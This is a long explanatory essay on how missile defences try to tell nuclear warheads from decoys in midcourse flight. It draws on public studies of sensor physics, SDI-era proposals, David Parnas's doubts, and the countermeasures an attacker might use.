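# Telling warheads from decoys in ballistic missile flight: what human experts and automated systems can do

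## The task and the question Parnas asked

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first few minutes of flight and then coasts to its target under gravity, like a thrown stone. Intercontinental ballistic missiles, which have ranges above 5,500 km, carry nuclear warheads out of the atmosphere and back down on another continent. Here "warhead" means both the weapon and the re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects it on the way down. The warhead travels through space with the rocket's last stage, debris and possibly decoys, which are objects meant only to draw fire. A defence that tries to hit the warhead in space must first work out which object it is, a task engineers call discrimination.

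The United States has worked on missile defences for about seventy years. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, this work has cost more than $500 billion in 2025 dollars, and no system has yet been shown to be capable of stopping even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. The difficulty of discrimination is a large part of the reason. In a 2012 review that Congress ordered, the US National Academies ranked discrimination as the most formidable challenge for a defence that works in space, and the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) quotes that judgment with approval.

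### Three phases of flight

The American Physical Society, the main professional body of US physicists, asked what it would take to stop one North Korean missile, or a salvo of ten, aimed at the United States. The flight to Boston has three phases, covers about 11,000 km and takes about 40 minutes.

During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the missile's engines leave a bright plume. The missile has not yet released anything, so a defence that struck then would not have to tell warheads from decoys, but reaching it in time is difficult. A ground-, sea- or air-launched interceptor typically has to start within about 500 km of the meeting point, from a base at least 100 km outside hostile territory, leave less than a minute after sensors detect the launch, and fly at 5 km per second or more. Interceptors in orbit are not constrained by borders, and the US government's Golden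 Dome programme is now paying for prototypes, but the physicists calculate that keeping one always within reach of a single launch site would require many hundreds or even thousands in orbit.

Midcourse begins when the last engine stops. The missile releases its warhead, and everything coasts through space for about 20 to 30 minutes. The terminal phase starts at an altitude of about 100 km, where the air begins to slow the falling objects, and lasts a minute or less.

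These figures depend on the missile and the route. For long-range missiles in general, War on the Rocks gives less than three minutes of boost for modern solid-fuel designs, 30 to 45 minutes of midcourse and about 30 seconds of terminal flight. Midcourse takes up most of the flight on either set of figures and may leave time for more than one shot. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only system that now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles, works in this phase.

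GMD destroys its target by collision, whereas some earlier designs would have set off a nuclear weapon near the incoming warhead. A modern interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a homing craft about 1.4 metres long with an infrared sensor and small thrusters, which steers itself into the path of the object it has selected. The booster brings the kill vehicle to about 7.2 km per second, and the warhead is moving at more than 7 km per second. If the two close at 10 km per second, each kilogram of the kill vehicle carries 50 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly twelve times what a kilogram of TNT releases. The kill vehicle can hit only one object, so the defence has to identify the warhead correctly. If it selects a decoy, the warhead continues on its way, however accurately the kill vehicle steers.

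### What travels with the warhead

The warhead and everything that flies with it make up the threat cloud. *How It Works*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes much of it as a "flying junk pile". Most of the junk would be there even if the attacker weren't trying to deceive anyone. It includes the spent upper stage, the modules that steered and released the payload, insulation, fragments from stage separation and unburned fuel. An attacker can add to this by deliberately breaking up the last stage, scattering chaff (material that reflects radar and clutters the picture) or inflating balloons of metal-coated plastic. Anything the attacker adds or alters to defeat the defence is a countermeasure. The warhead is only about a metre long and can resemble the other pieces to radar and infrared sensors.

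All these things stay together because gravity accelerates objects at the same rate whatever their mass. At a distance r from the Earth's centre, that rate is GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the Earth. A balloon and a warhead that leave the missile at the same speed and in the same direction therefore follow the same path. In the atmosphere, drag also slows an object at a rate of ρv²CA/2m, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C a number that depends on shape, A the frontal area and m the mass. Because this rate is inversely proportional to mass, drag slows a 1 kg balloon 500 times as fast as a 500 kg warhead of the same size and shape at the same height and speed.

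### Why the defence cannot wait, or shoot at everything

The drag formula implies that light objects fall behind heavy ones in the atmosphere, so a defence could wait for the cloud to re-enter and shoot at what is left. But the American Physical Society estimates that the air strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. An interceptor launched then and averaging 3 km per second would cover 30 km. Batteries that wait this long therefore have to stand next to whatever they protect, and each can cover a city or a base but not a country. War on the Rocks estimates that scores of them would be needed just to attempt the defence of selected command sites, infrastructure and population centres.

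Waiting would not remove every decoy either. The CSIS history *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* describes heavy decoys with enough heat shielding to re-enter convincingly, and light ones with small rockets that push them down into the atmosphere so they seem to fall like heavier objects. Heavy decoys take up payload that the attacker could have used for another warhead, so waiting does at least make deception harder. The National Academies still concluded that "no practical missile defense system can avoid the need for midcourse discrimination".

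The defender's other option is to attack every object that might be the warhead. This could be sensible against a missile that releases a warhead and two or three large pieces of debris. CSIS describes firing more interceptors, or putting several kill vehicles on each one, as the normal response to poor discrimination. This stops working when the number of objects grows. The American Physical Society gives a figure of four or five interceptors for each object that the defence cannot classify, so GMD's 44 interceptors would run out after about ten objects. Balloons are light, and one missile can carry many. Discrimination can therefore be useful without being perfect, since a defence that could safely dismiss nine-tenths of the objects might have enough interceptors for the rest. Dismissing them safely is difficult, however, because a single nuclear warhead among them is enough to destroy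 a city.

### David Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called "Star Wars". It aimed to build a far larger shield than GMD, in which computers would control the tracking and attack of a mass of Soviet missiles through all three phases of flight.

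David Parnas, one of the founders of software engineering and then a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, had long experience of weapons work. *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987) dates his first job for the US Navy to 1971 and describes a project, begun in 1978, to rewrite a fighter jet's navigation and weapon-delivery software. In May 1985 the SDI office invited him onto its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management to help identify the computing problems that stood in the way of an effective defence. He went to the first meeting, spent two weeks writing position papers, and resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* called this the first known resignation of a scientist hired by the SDI office. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter. The one on artificial intelligence, in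 *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), argued that programs modelled on human experts could not help much with a task that had no experts. In it he asked whether there were people who could look at missiles in ballistic flight and tell warheads from decoys "with high reliability and confidence".

Parnas offered no evidence on the point, and his wording shows that he expected the answer to be no. The public argument that summer was about software in general. Commander James Offutt, the SDI official Parnas had addressed his letter to, told the New York Times it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable. He said the purpose of the research was to find better ones, and that computer simulation would make realistic testing possible. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, told the Los Angeles Times he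 was not convinced that the system was feasible or that it was infeasible. Neither man's published remarks dealt with decoys.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

Whether anyone can reliably tell warheads from decoys depends on what "reliably" means. It can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

The most modest standard is that a judge, whether a person or a machine, can reliably pick out the warhead when it already has detailed descriptions of the warhead and the decoys. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the US programme, argues that American tests have assumed such descriptions are available. The computer compares what the sensors detect with stored data on each object and looks for a unique match. This can fail even with familiar objects. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys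 white paper* (2019) describes two flights, in 1997 and 1998, in which a kill vehicle flew past a group of objects only to observe them and could not distinguish some of them from the mock warhead. Later tests used decoys that looked different from the warhead.

It is much harder to be reliable on unseen decoys, which an enemy builds in secret and first releases in war. Parnas had this case in mind when he wrote that the defence would face decoys "whose characteristics are also unknown". He reasoned that programmers must make assumptions about the targets to decide how the software recognises an object, how often it takes measurements and what it filters out as noise. An enemy who changes the targets on the day of battle can make those assumptions wrong without the defenders noticing. Some countermeasures are also easier to keep secret than others. The American Physical Society notes that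 an attacker might need to flight-test decoys built as copies of the warhead, and foreign radars can observe a flight test. A balloon that encloses the warhead and hides its appearance might need only ground tests, which can be done indoors and out of sight.

Experts disagree about how well such secret devices would work. The American Physical Society regards the physics as well established and effective countermeasures as probably within reach of many states. CSIS replies that analysts have taken this too much for granted, and cites Britain's troubled Chevaline programme as a sign of how slow and expensive the work can be. (The critics are not wholly independent of one another, since Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists co-chaired the physicists' study.) CSIS also describes a 1961 Soviet trial in which, according to the defence system's chief designer, Grigory Kisunko, the operators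 could distinguish inflatable decoys and intercepted the missile. The operators succeeded at something like Parnas's task, but the trial is weak evidence about unseen decoys. Kisunko was describing his own system, and the operators may well have known what to expect because the decoys came from Soviet laboratories.

The most demanding standard is that a judge be proven reliable in advance. A judge might be right about every decoy an enemy could send, yet the defender might have no good grounds for believing so before the attack. Parnas required confidence as well as reliability, and most of his essays were about confidence. He argued that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use, and so "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

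A defender who wants to be 95 percent sure that a judge is right more than 90 percent of the time needs 29 independent trials without an error. A judge that is right exactly 90 percent of the time would get all 29 right with a probability of 0.9 to the power of 29, or just under 5 percent. For a success rate above 99 percent, the defender needs 299 trials without an error. Someone also has to know for certain which object was the warhead in each trial to mark the answers. This knowledge is called ground truth, and a defender has it for its own test flights but rarely for an enemy's.

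Offutt's simulations could cheaply supply hundreds of trials in which the identity of every object is known. But the calculation holds only if the trials resemble the attack, and a simulated cloud contains only the decoys its programmers thought of. Three hundred correct answers in such a simulation would be good evidence that the judge is reliable on known objects, but little evidence of how the judge would handle a decoy that nobody on the defending side had imagined.

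## What sensors can measure: shape, motion, heat and mass

A warhead and a balloon released together follow the same path through space, so defenders could track both perfectly for half an hour and still not know which was heavier. They have to infer mass from something else, such as how an object turns, how quickly it warms and cools, or how far it recoils when pushed. Failing that, they can look for differences in shape and surface. Engineers call any measurable property that may differ between warhead and decoy a discriminant.

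The instruments differ in where their signal comes from. A radar sends out radio waves and records the echo. An infrared telescope records the heat that an object itself radiates. Cameras for visible and ultraviolet light depend mostly on reflected sunlight. A laser radar, or ladar, works like ordinary radar but uses light instead of radio waves.

### Radar: echo, length and spin

The simplest thing a radar measures is the strength of the echo. The power it receives is PG²λ²s/((4π)³R⁴), where P is the transmitted power, G is how tightly the antenna concentrates it, λ is the wavelength and R is the distance to the object. The object's radar cross-section, s, is an area that expresses how strongly it reflects back towards the radar. The delay of the echo gives R, so the radar can solve for s. Because R is raised to the fourth power, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a sixteenth.

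Radar cross-section depends much more on shape than on size. A metal ball 2 m across has a cross-section of about 3 m². A flat 1 m² metal plate has a cross-section of about 14,000 m² when it faces a radar with a 3 cm wavelength, but a slight tilt sends almost all of that echo away from the radar. A cone pointing at the radar reflects far less than the same cone seen from the side. A single reading therefore reveals little, and the useful information comes from how the echo rises and falls as the object turns.

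A radar can also measure length. Two points on an object return separate echoes only if their distances from the radar differ by more than c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the signal. With a bandwidth of 1 GHz, this distance is 15 cm. A 2 m cone pointing at the radar is about 13 times as long, so its tip, joints and base can return separate echoes. If the cone points at an angle θ to the line of sight, the radar measures only the length times cos θ, so it cannot measure length from directly side-on.

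An ordinary radar shows very little detail across the line of sight, since its beam may be tens of kilometres wide by the time it reaches the target. Engineers get round this with the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the reflecting point moves towards or away from the radar. The shift is 2v/λ, where v is the speed along the line of sight and λ is the radar's wavelength. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, gives the example of a cone-shaped warhead 30 cm across that turns once a second. Its rim moves at about 0.94 metres per second, which shifts the echo of a 3 cm radar by about 60 Hz. The tip of the cone lies on the axis and hardly moves, so its echo has almost no shift. Plotting distance against frequency shift produces a rough picture of the cone. Ground radars have made such pictures of satellites and re-entry vehicles since the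 early 1970s.

The method works only if the radar can detect some rotation. The example assumes that something on the rim, such as a seam or a bolt, returns its own echo. A perfectly smooth cone spinning about its axis presents the same surface at every moment, so its spin produces no shift. The Army Science Board (1989), which advised the US Army, thought American radars had measured the size, mass, spin and wobble of Soviet warheads well, but it was not sure that a defence could rely on smaller features, such as the exact points on a warhead that reflect most strongly. The Soviets might already have been obscuring those features, perhaps by accident.

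### What motion reveals about mass

Warheads spin so that they re-enter the atmosphere nose first. If the release is not perfectly clean, the nose also traces a circle, a wobble called coning. For a symmetrical object turning freely in space, the coning rate is Iₐω/(Iₜ cos θ), where ω is the rate of spin about the long axis and θ is the angle of the cone. Iₐ and Iₜ are the moments of inertia, or resistance to changes in rotation, about the long axis and across it. Only the ratio of the two moments appears in the formula, so the mass cancels out. A hollow copy with its weight in the right places can therefore spin and cone exactly as the warhead does.

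Mass matters more at the moment of release, because a given kick changes an object's rotation in inverse proportion to its moment of inertia. The light copies that the Army Science Board considered weigh 2 to 5 percent as much as the warhead, so if their proportions are the same they react 20 to 50 times as strongly. Such kicks are hard to avoid. The rocket stage that releases the objects (the "bus") fires small thrusters, and their exhaust strikes whatever has just left. Inflating a decoy jolts it too. The board cited laboratory measurements of the exhaust and an inflation experiment on the 1988 satellite Delta 181 as signs that the resulting motion could be large enough to detect. It expected decoys to show a wider spread of motions than warheads and thought this might become one of the best ways to tell them apart. It also noted that small devices on the decoys might damp the motion, and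 that nobody would know the real size of the effect until the Soviets flight-tested decoys within view.

A ladar might also estimate the mass of each object the bus releases by measuring how much the release changes the bus's speed. If a warhead makes up one-fifteenth of the total weight and separates from the bus at 15 cm per second, the warhead gains 14 cm per second and the bus loses 1 cm per second. Releasing a balloon would barely change the bus's speed. The ladar would have to observe the moment of release and measure speed to within 1 cm per second. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this very challenging and noted that an attacker could defeat the method by releasing a warhead and a decoy together.

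Light has a wavelength tens of thousands of times shorter than radar's, so the rim that shifts a radar echo by 60 Hz shifts a ladar echo by 3.8 million Hz. In principle, a ladar could detect the vibration of an object's skin. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that light decoys might vibrate tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second, and warheads less than a few thousand times. Firepond, a laser that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built in 1981, had a beam fine enough to separate objects 3 m apart at 3,000 km. But by 1988 ladars had been used only in tests, and no defence depended on one.

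### Infrared: brightness and colour

Every object radiates heat. The total power is εσAT⁴, where A is the surface area, T the temperature in kelvins and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. The emissivity, ε, is a number between 0 and 1 that is high for most paints and low for shiny metal. A 3 m² surface at 300 K, about room temperature, with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 1,240 watts.

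*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a study by physicists and engineers critical of the planned US defence, estimated that an infrared satellite the Pentagon was then developing could detect a room-temperature warhead from about 35,000 km. This holds only against the cold background of space. The Earth is also near room temperature, so a sensor looking down at a warhead has little contrast and usually has to wait until the warhead rises above the horizon.

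In an infrared telescope with a half-metre mirror, a warhead 1,000 km away appears as a single dot, and several objects close together may merge into one. The smallest angle a telescope can resolve is roughly λ/d, where λ is the wavelength of the light and d is the diameter of the mirror. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, that angle corresponds to 20 m at this distance. Visible and ultraviolet light give finer pictures because their wavelengths are shorter. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 28 cm ultraviolet mirror could match the resolution of a 4 m mirror working at 4.3 micrometres, though the ultraviolet mirror would need far more precise polishing. Visible and ultraviolet cameras also need sunlight, moonlight or light from the Earth, unless a laser illuminates the target.

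The brightness of a dot is ambiguous because area, emissivity and temperature all affect it. An object at 357 K is as bright overall as one of the same size at 300 K with twice the emissivity. Colour can distinguish them because an object radiates most strongly at a wavelength of 2,898/T micrometres, which is about 10 micrometres at 300 K and 8 at 357 K. By comparing brightness in two or more bands, a sensor can estimate the temperature without first knowing the emissivity. Most SDI designs called for three bands. This method works well if the emissivity is about the same in every band, but real surfaces vary. A shiny surface also reflects heat from the Earth, which may be mistaken for the object's own.

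Once an object's temperature is known, its brightness gives the product of its emissivity and area, but not either one separately. Changes in brightness can also hint at shape, since a tumbling cone presents a changing area to the sensor, while a uniform sphere always looks the same.

### Cooling as a substitute for weighing

Temperature is useful mainly for how quickly it changes. A heavy object stores more heat than a light one, so it warms and cools more slowly. The rate of change is (Q − εσAT⁴)/mc, where Q is the heat absorbed each second, εσAT⁴ the heat radiated each second, m the mass and c the specific heat, the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one kelvin.

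A 1 kg balloon and a 300 kg warhead, each with the 3 m² surface described above and a specific heat of 1,000 joules per kilogram per kelvin, both radiate 1,240 watts. Leaving aside absorbed heat for now, the balloon at first cools by about 1.2 K per second, while the warhead takes four minutes to cool by 1 K and loses only about 7 K in half an hour. A sensor that could follow their temperatures for even a minute could easily tell them apart.

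An object in space absorbs heat from the Earth and, for much of the time, from the Sun, so it moves towards an equilibrium temperature at which it absorbs as much as it radiates. For a sphere, Sessler and colleagues give this temperature as the fourth root of [(S + Sᵣ)α/ε + E]/4σ. S is direct sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), Sᵣ is sunlight reflected from the Earth (about 0.3 of that), E is the Earth's own infrared (240 watts per square metre), and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. In sunlight the temperature depends on the ratio of α, the fraction of sunlight the surface absorbs, to ε, its infrared emissivity, and not on the sphere's size. A sunlit sphere with white titanium-dioxide paint settles at 227 K, one with black paint at 314 K and one in shiny aluminium foil at 454 K. In the Earth's shadow the sunlight terms disappear, and a sphere settles at about 180 K whatever its coating.

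Including the Earth's heat changes the example only slightly in the dark. At 300 K the balloon absorbs about 13 percent as much heat as it radiates, so it initially cools by 1.1 K a second instead of 1.2. Sunlight makes a much larger difference. A black balloon released at 300 K warms up instead of cooling, while one with a certain aluminium-silicone paint has an equilibrium temperature of 299 K, so its temperature barely changes. The warhead's temperature also barely changes, because of its mass, so in steady sunlight the painted balloon and the warhead may have nearly the same temperature for the whole flight.

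This is why crossing into or out of the Earth's shadow matters so much. Without sunlight, the balloon with the aluminium-silicone paint cools from 299 K towards 180 K. It cools more slowly than the balloon in the first calculation because the paint has an emissivity of only 0.28, but a 1 kg balloon with 3 m² of surface would still lose about 40 K in three minutes. A 300 kg warhead with the same paint would lose about 2 K in half an hour. However, an attacker who chooses the hour of launch has some control over whether and when the missile crosses the boundary.

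These calculations also treat each object as having a single temperature, but a sensor detects only the outside. A warhead's heat shield conducts heat poorly, so its surface can cool well before the metal beneath, and the warhead may look lighter than it is. Its sunlit and dark sides will also differ in temperature, and radioactive material inside adds a little heat. The assumption that the whole object responds quickly is safer for balloons. Sessler and colleagues calculated that a half-kilogram balloon 3 m across would reach equilibrium within a minute or two and a 3 kg one usually within a few minutes, while a warhead would take many hours. An attacker can reduce this difference by insulating the warhead's surface from its interior.

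The measurement has to be precise, because a warhead that cools by 7 K from 300 K loses only about 9 percent of its total brightness. If a sensor's response drifts by a similar amount in half an hour, the drift could hide the cooling or be mistaken for it. A fast-cooling balloon is easier to recognise, but the right paint may stop it cooling in sunlight.

### Where each object will land

A radar that tracks an object accurately can predict where it will come down. The bus pushes objects away in slightly different directions and at slightly different speeds, so they drift apart. On a straight-line estimate, a decoy that leaves sideways at 1 metre per second is 1.8 km off course after half an hour. The Army Science Board expected a ground-based radar to predict impact points to within about 100 m, which would be accurate enough to detect that difference.

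How useful this is depends on what the defence is protecting. A nuclear weapon has to land within a few hundred metres of a missile silo to destroy it, so a defence of silos can ignore an object that will miss by 1.8 km, even if it is a warhead. For a city, nearly everything a missile releases towards it will come down close enough to be dangerous if it is a warhead. Kintner (1983), in *Exoatmospheric Ballistic Missile Defense*, a technical overview written at MIT, noted that a large nuclear weapon can devastate an unprotected target from up to ten miles away. The method also assumes that the warhead cannot steer.

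### Why several sensors are better than one

Combining instruments can remove ambiguities that each leaves. A radar might establish an object's length and width, and so its approximate area. The object's infrared colours then give its temperature, and its infrared brightness gives emissivity times area. Dividing that product by the area from the radar gives the emissivity. If the infrared sensor also measures how fast the object cools in shadow, the defence can use the cooling formula to estimate its mass, which none of these instruments measures directly. This works only if the surface is in good thermal contact with the interior.

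Using several tests also makes a decoy less likely to pass as a warhead. If a decoy has a one in ten chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has a one in a thousand chance of passing them all. Real tests are less independent, since a coat of paint can alter an object's visible brightness, infrared brightness and equilibrium temperature all at once. Radar and infrared measurements overlap less because they depend on different properties. Adding weight to a decoy to correct its motion also uses up payload. The Army Science Board argued that an attacker might counter any single discriminant but would have far more trouble countering all of them together. It admitted that nobody could fully quantify this advantage and based its argument on engineering experience.

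The defence also has to match each sensor's measurements to the right object. An infrared camera measures two angles but not distance, so the defence has to find the distance by comparing views from two satellites, using a laser, or tracking the object for some hundreds of seconds and calculating its path. If a 20 m patch of sky contains a warhead and two balloons, the radar may record three objects while the telescope records one. A computer that pairs them wrongly will assign a balloon's temperature to the warhead. Proposed defences therefore tend to require long periods of simultaneous viewing. The American Physical Society describes a 2012 National Academies design that would have relied on radars and infrared sensors observing the same objects together for as long as possible.

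### Pushing, heating and irradiating the objects

By the late 1980s many SDI engineers doubted that observation alone could distinguish warheads from decoys. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a consensus among them that the Soviet Union could probably build decoys that looked nearly the same as warheads to radar and infrared sensors. The engineers proposed disturbing each object and measuring how it reacted, which they called interactive discrimination. This appealed to them because the reaction would depend on mass, the hardest property to counterfeit cheaply.

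One proposal was to warm each object with a laser and measure the temperature change with a separate infrared sensor. If the heat spreads evenly, absorbing 10,000 joules warms a 1 kg balloon by 10 K and a 300 kg warhead by 0.03 K. But heat takes time to spread, so a warhead's outer layer could warm nearly as much as a balloon's skin. An attacker could bring the two temperatures closer by insulating the warhead or by giving decoys a surface that absorbs less laser light. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that laser heating would have limited use against a determined opponent.

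A much more intense pulse would boil material off the surface, and the escaping vapour would push the object the opposite way. The change in speed is the impulse divided by the mass, so a lighter decoy would recoil more than a warhead. This method required 7 to 30 times as much energy per unit of area, delivered in microseconds, and a ladar to measure the recoil. A cone's recoil would depend on which way it was facing. Small thrusters could imitate or cancel the push.

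The SDI office preferred a beam of fast-moving hydrogen atoms. An accelerator in orbit would bring hydrogen ions (atoms with an extra electron) to about half the speed of light. Magnets would aim the ions, and a thin foil or gas would then strip off the extra electron so that the Earth's magnetic field would not bend the beam off course. The atoms would penetrate several centimetres into a warhead and release neutrons and gamma rays, which other satellites would detect. A light balloon contains too little material to produce much radiation, even with paint or thin insulation added. The beam would therefore have been a more direct test of mass than any other proposed method.

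The design also needed several hundred detector satellites. With the technology of the time, each could weigh up to 30 tonnes, which engineers hoped to reduce to 5. The accelerator's energy had to increase twentyfold. If an object produced no neutrons, it might be a decoy or the beam might have missed it, so designers needed a second sensor to look for the ultraviolet glow of a hit. If hundreds of thousands of objects had survived the earlier layers of the defence, each accelerator would have had to test between 3 and 50 of them every second to finish in 15 minutes.

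The remaining, simpler proposal was for a rocket to release a cloud of dust in front of the oncoming objects, where collisions would slow light ones more than heavy ones. By a rough calculation, a 1 kg balloon that absorbs 0.14 grams of dust at a closing speed of 7 km per second loses 1 metre per second, while a 300 kg warhead that absorbs the same amount loses about 3 millimetres per second. Putting that much dust in the path of every square metre would take about 140 kg per square kilometre of cloud, and more if particles passed straight through the balloon's thin skin. The Army Science Board thought the idea feasible in principle, but said engineers had given it little attention because large payloads and careful dispensing would make it expensive. It recommended a small research programme in case everything else failed.

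In 1988 no military system used any of these methods. A later and less ambitious American programme aimed to put lasers on drones to track objects and help tell them apart. The American Physical Society reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2022 included no money for this programme.

### How well theory predicted what the sensors measured

All of these discriminants depend on knowing what to expect. A defence that measures infrared brightness, for example, needs to know how bright a warhead should be. American engineers calculated this with a computer model called the Optical Signature Code and compared its results with measurements of test objects in space.

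In its 1989 review, the Army Science Board called the long-wave infrared results "almost invariably anomalous". Objects had the wrong brightness, the wrong mixture of wavelengths, or a brightness that changed over time in ways the model had not predicted. The Board named five experiments whose results disagreed with the model: the Fly-along Infrared probe, the Designating Optical Tracker, the Homing Overlay Experiment, Have Jeep and Delta 181. Americans had built and launched the objects themselves, so secrecy about Soviet designs cannot explain the discrepancies. Radar measurements, by contrast, were "reasonably consistent".

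The board did not know the cause. Many of the experiments had no source of known brightness in view during the flight, so engineers could not easily tell a faulty sensor from a faulty prediction. The board also suspected that the model might leave out some relevant physics. When an insulating cover on Delta 181 crossed between sunlight and shadow, it did not behave as it had in a vacuum chamber. The board thought air trapped between its layers might have escaped too slowly, which would have made the cover a poorer insulator. This cast doubt on the model, but it also suggested that such covers might be harder to build than critics assumed, which could help the defence.

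The board's findings deserve some weight because it was not hostile to missile defence. It complained that critics invented countermeasures without regard for cost or difficulty, and it recommended a larger programme under Army leadership. Wanting a larger programme gave it a reason to emphasise how much remained unknown, but little reason to invent a series of failed predictions in the Army's own experiments.

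One of the five experiments, the Homing Overlay Experiment, was also a well-known success. On 10 June 1984 its interceptor used an infrared sensor to find a mock warhead over the Pacific and steer into it. To home on a single object, a sensor needs only a spot brighter than the sky around it, whereas choosing among several objects requires the defence to know how bright the right one should be. The target was also easy to find, because it was significantly brighter than real warheads of the time, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

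The largest effort to resolve the anomalies was a satellite, the Midcourse Space Experiment (MSX). It grew out of a 1987–88 study that found, according to Stair (1996), that infrared sensors did not necessarily need the one-metre mirrors designers had assumed. MSX's infrared mirror was about 39 cm across. Stair and Mill's *The Midcourse Space Experiment (MSX)* (1997) reports that the satellite was launched on 24 April 1996 and was collecting data on objects like those an intercontinental missile releases, and on the sky and the Earth behind them.

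Mill and Guilmain's *The MSX Mission Objectives*, published the same year as the launch, describes a programme that addressed most of the board's complaints. MSX carried six metal spheres, each 2 cm across, to release into its field of view. Engineers could check the sensors in flight against these spheres, whose properties they knew precisely, and against about 30 reference stars. One dedicated missile was to release 26 objects, and at least one of each type of object on the target flights would carry instruments to record its own temperature and motion. Aircraft, ships and ground stations would observe the same objects. The designers kept the raw data separate from the calibration so that they could correct all the earlier measurements if they later found an error.

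MSX therefore provided better data, but that alone did not show that the model was right. According to Sessler and colleagues, the satellite's infrared radiometer could separate objects 1,000 km away only if they were at least 90 m apart, so it could not show much of what happened within a tight cluster. The two fly-past tests of 1997 and 1998, which took place after MSX was in orbit, used a different sensor and did not test the Optical Signature Code directly. However, some objects in those tests were confused with the mock warhead, which suggests that discrimination was still unreliable even among American-made objects. The planned targets for MSX were also American-made, so accurate predictions for them would not have shown that engineers could predict the appearance of an enemy's decoys, whose shape, coating, weight and motion they would have to guess.

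## How an attacker hides the differences

Every discriminant relies on a measurable difference between the warhead and the decoys. An attacker can make the decoys more like the warhead, make the warhead more like the decoys, or stop the sensors from measuring either. Each method uses up payload and has to work in space the first time it is used in a real attack.

### Replica decoys and swarms of balloons

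A replica decoy is a light object with the same shape, surface, spin and wobble as the warhead. It hides almost every difference that sensors could use to tell the two apart, and an ideal replica would look identical to the warhead on radar and infrared sensors. In 1989 the Army Science Board thought a Soviet missile might release about ten replicas at each point where it released a warhead. Each replica would weigh 2 to 5 percent as much as a warhead, so ten would weigh 20 to 50 percent as much. Replicas are also bulky, unless the attacker packs them in canisters and inflates them in space.

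Thruster exhaust or inflation can give such light decoys unwanted motion. The board thought a long sleeve on the bus might shield them from the exhaust, but did not expect the first Soviet response to include one. The bus could also shut off its thrusters while releasing the decoys. American experience showed that this was possible, but it might prolong the release and give SDI's planned orbital interceptors more time to attack the bus before it finished. The board warned that many countermeasures solve one of the attacker's problems but make another worse.

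Simple balloons are much less convincing, and the attacker relies on their number. The board described about 100 small packages leaving the bus within 20 seconds at each release point, each inflating into a spinning balloon roughly the size of a warhead. A sensor that watched one long enough could dismiss it by its brightness, cooling or rotation. But the balloons would vary, and a quick look could not tell some of them from the warhead. If a quick look ruled out 95 of them, five would still need closer study at every release point. The board thought an all-out Soviet attack might involve 10,000 warheads and a million decoys and other penetration aids, so the balloons would strain the sensors and computers even if no single balloon was hard to identify.

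Briefers told the board that the planned system could reduce the number of balloons to an acceptable level without overloading its computers. The board was cautious about this claim because some earlier studies had solved the problem by assuming an enemy who made it easy. It recommended checking that the simulated balloons were as difficult to handle as real ones could be.

### Shrouds, clouds and crowding

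A thermal shroud is an insulating cover around the warhead. It counters the cooling test and, with the right surface, also makes the warhead dimmer. The Army Science Board heard that a little heat leaks through the insulation, so a sensor could detect the difference if it observed for long enough. The Army then showed that a slightly thicker shroud would remove that difference. The attacker's main risk is that the insulation may work less well in space, as the Delta 181 results suggested.

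Sessler and colleagues also analysed a cooled shroud, which is meant to prevent the kill vehicle from detecting the warhead at all. An object at 150 K emits a sixteenth as much heat as one at 300 K. Cooling the shroud therefore hides the warhead from infrared homing but not from radar. The missile has to carry the cooling system, and the shroud may still reflect sunlight or heat from the Earth.

Chaff and aerosols hide the warhead in a cloud. Chaff produces a strong radar echo, and an aerosol of fine particles reflects the Earth's infrared radiation. The attacker can release many clouds and put warheads in only some of them, so the defence cannot tell which are empty. The board thought this might be easier than building decoys that match a warhead's temperature and motion. The cost depends on how dense the clouds must be. A radar that can separate echoes 15 cm apart may pick out the warhead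 unless there is enough chaff in the same thin slice of space. American missiles could already release chaff, and the Air Force had cancelled an aerosol programme that was making progress. The board thought SDI planners might have made an important mistake by giving these clouds so little attention.

Other methods work because a modern kill vehicle has to hit the warhead directly. An attacker can place objects 10 to 100 m from the warhead, close enough that they and the warhead appear as a single dot to a tracking sensor, but far enough apart that a kill vehicle can hit one and miss the warhead. An attacker can also surround the warhead with a very large balloon, which the kill vehicle may pass through without touching what is inside. Both methods would offer less protection against the nuclear-armed interceptors of earlier designs. SDI planners considered sending a large net ahead of the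 interceptors to sweep such objects away. The board expected both methods to take the Soviets longer than ordinary decoys because they require careful positioning.

### Nuclear explosions in space

An attacker can also use a nuclear weapon to blind the sensors. The explosion ionises the thin gas at high altitude, and the ionised gas weakens and bends radar signals. According to the American Physical Society, a 1-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create an ionised region more than 400 km across, which within 15 minutes would extend from altitudes below 300 km to nearly 1,000 km. Pentagon research in 1963 found that much smaller and thinner regions caused tracking errors averaging 4 km in ultra-high-frequency radars, the type that GMD uses for tracking. An object's apparent radar cross-section varied by a factor of 10,000.

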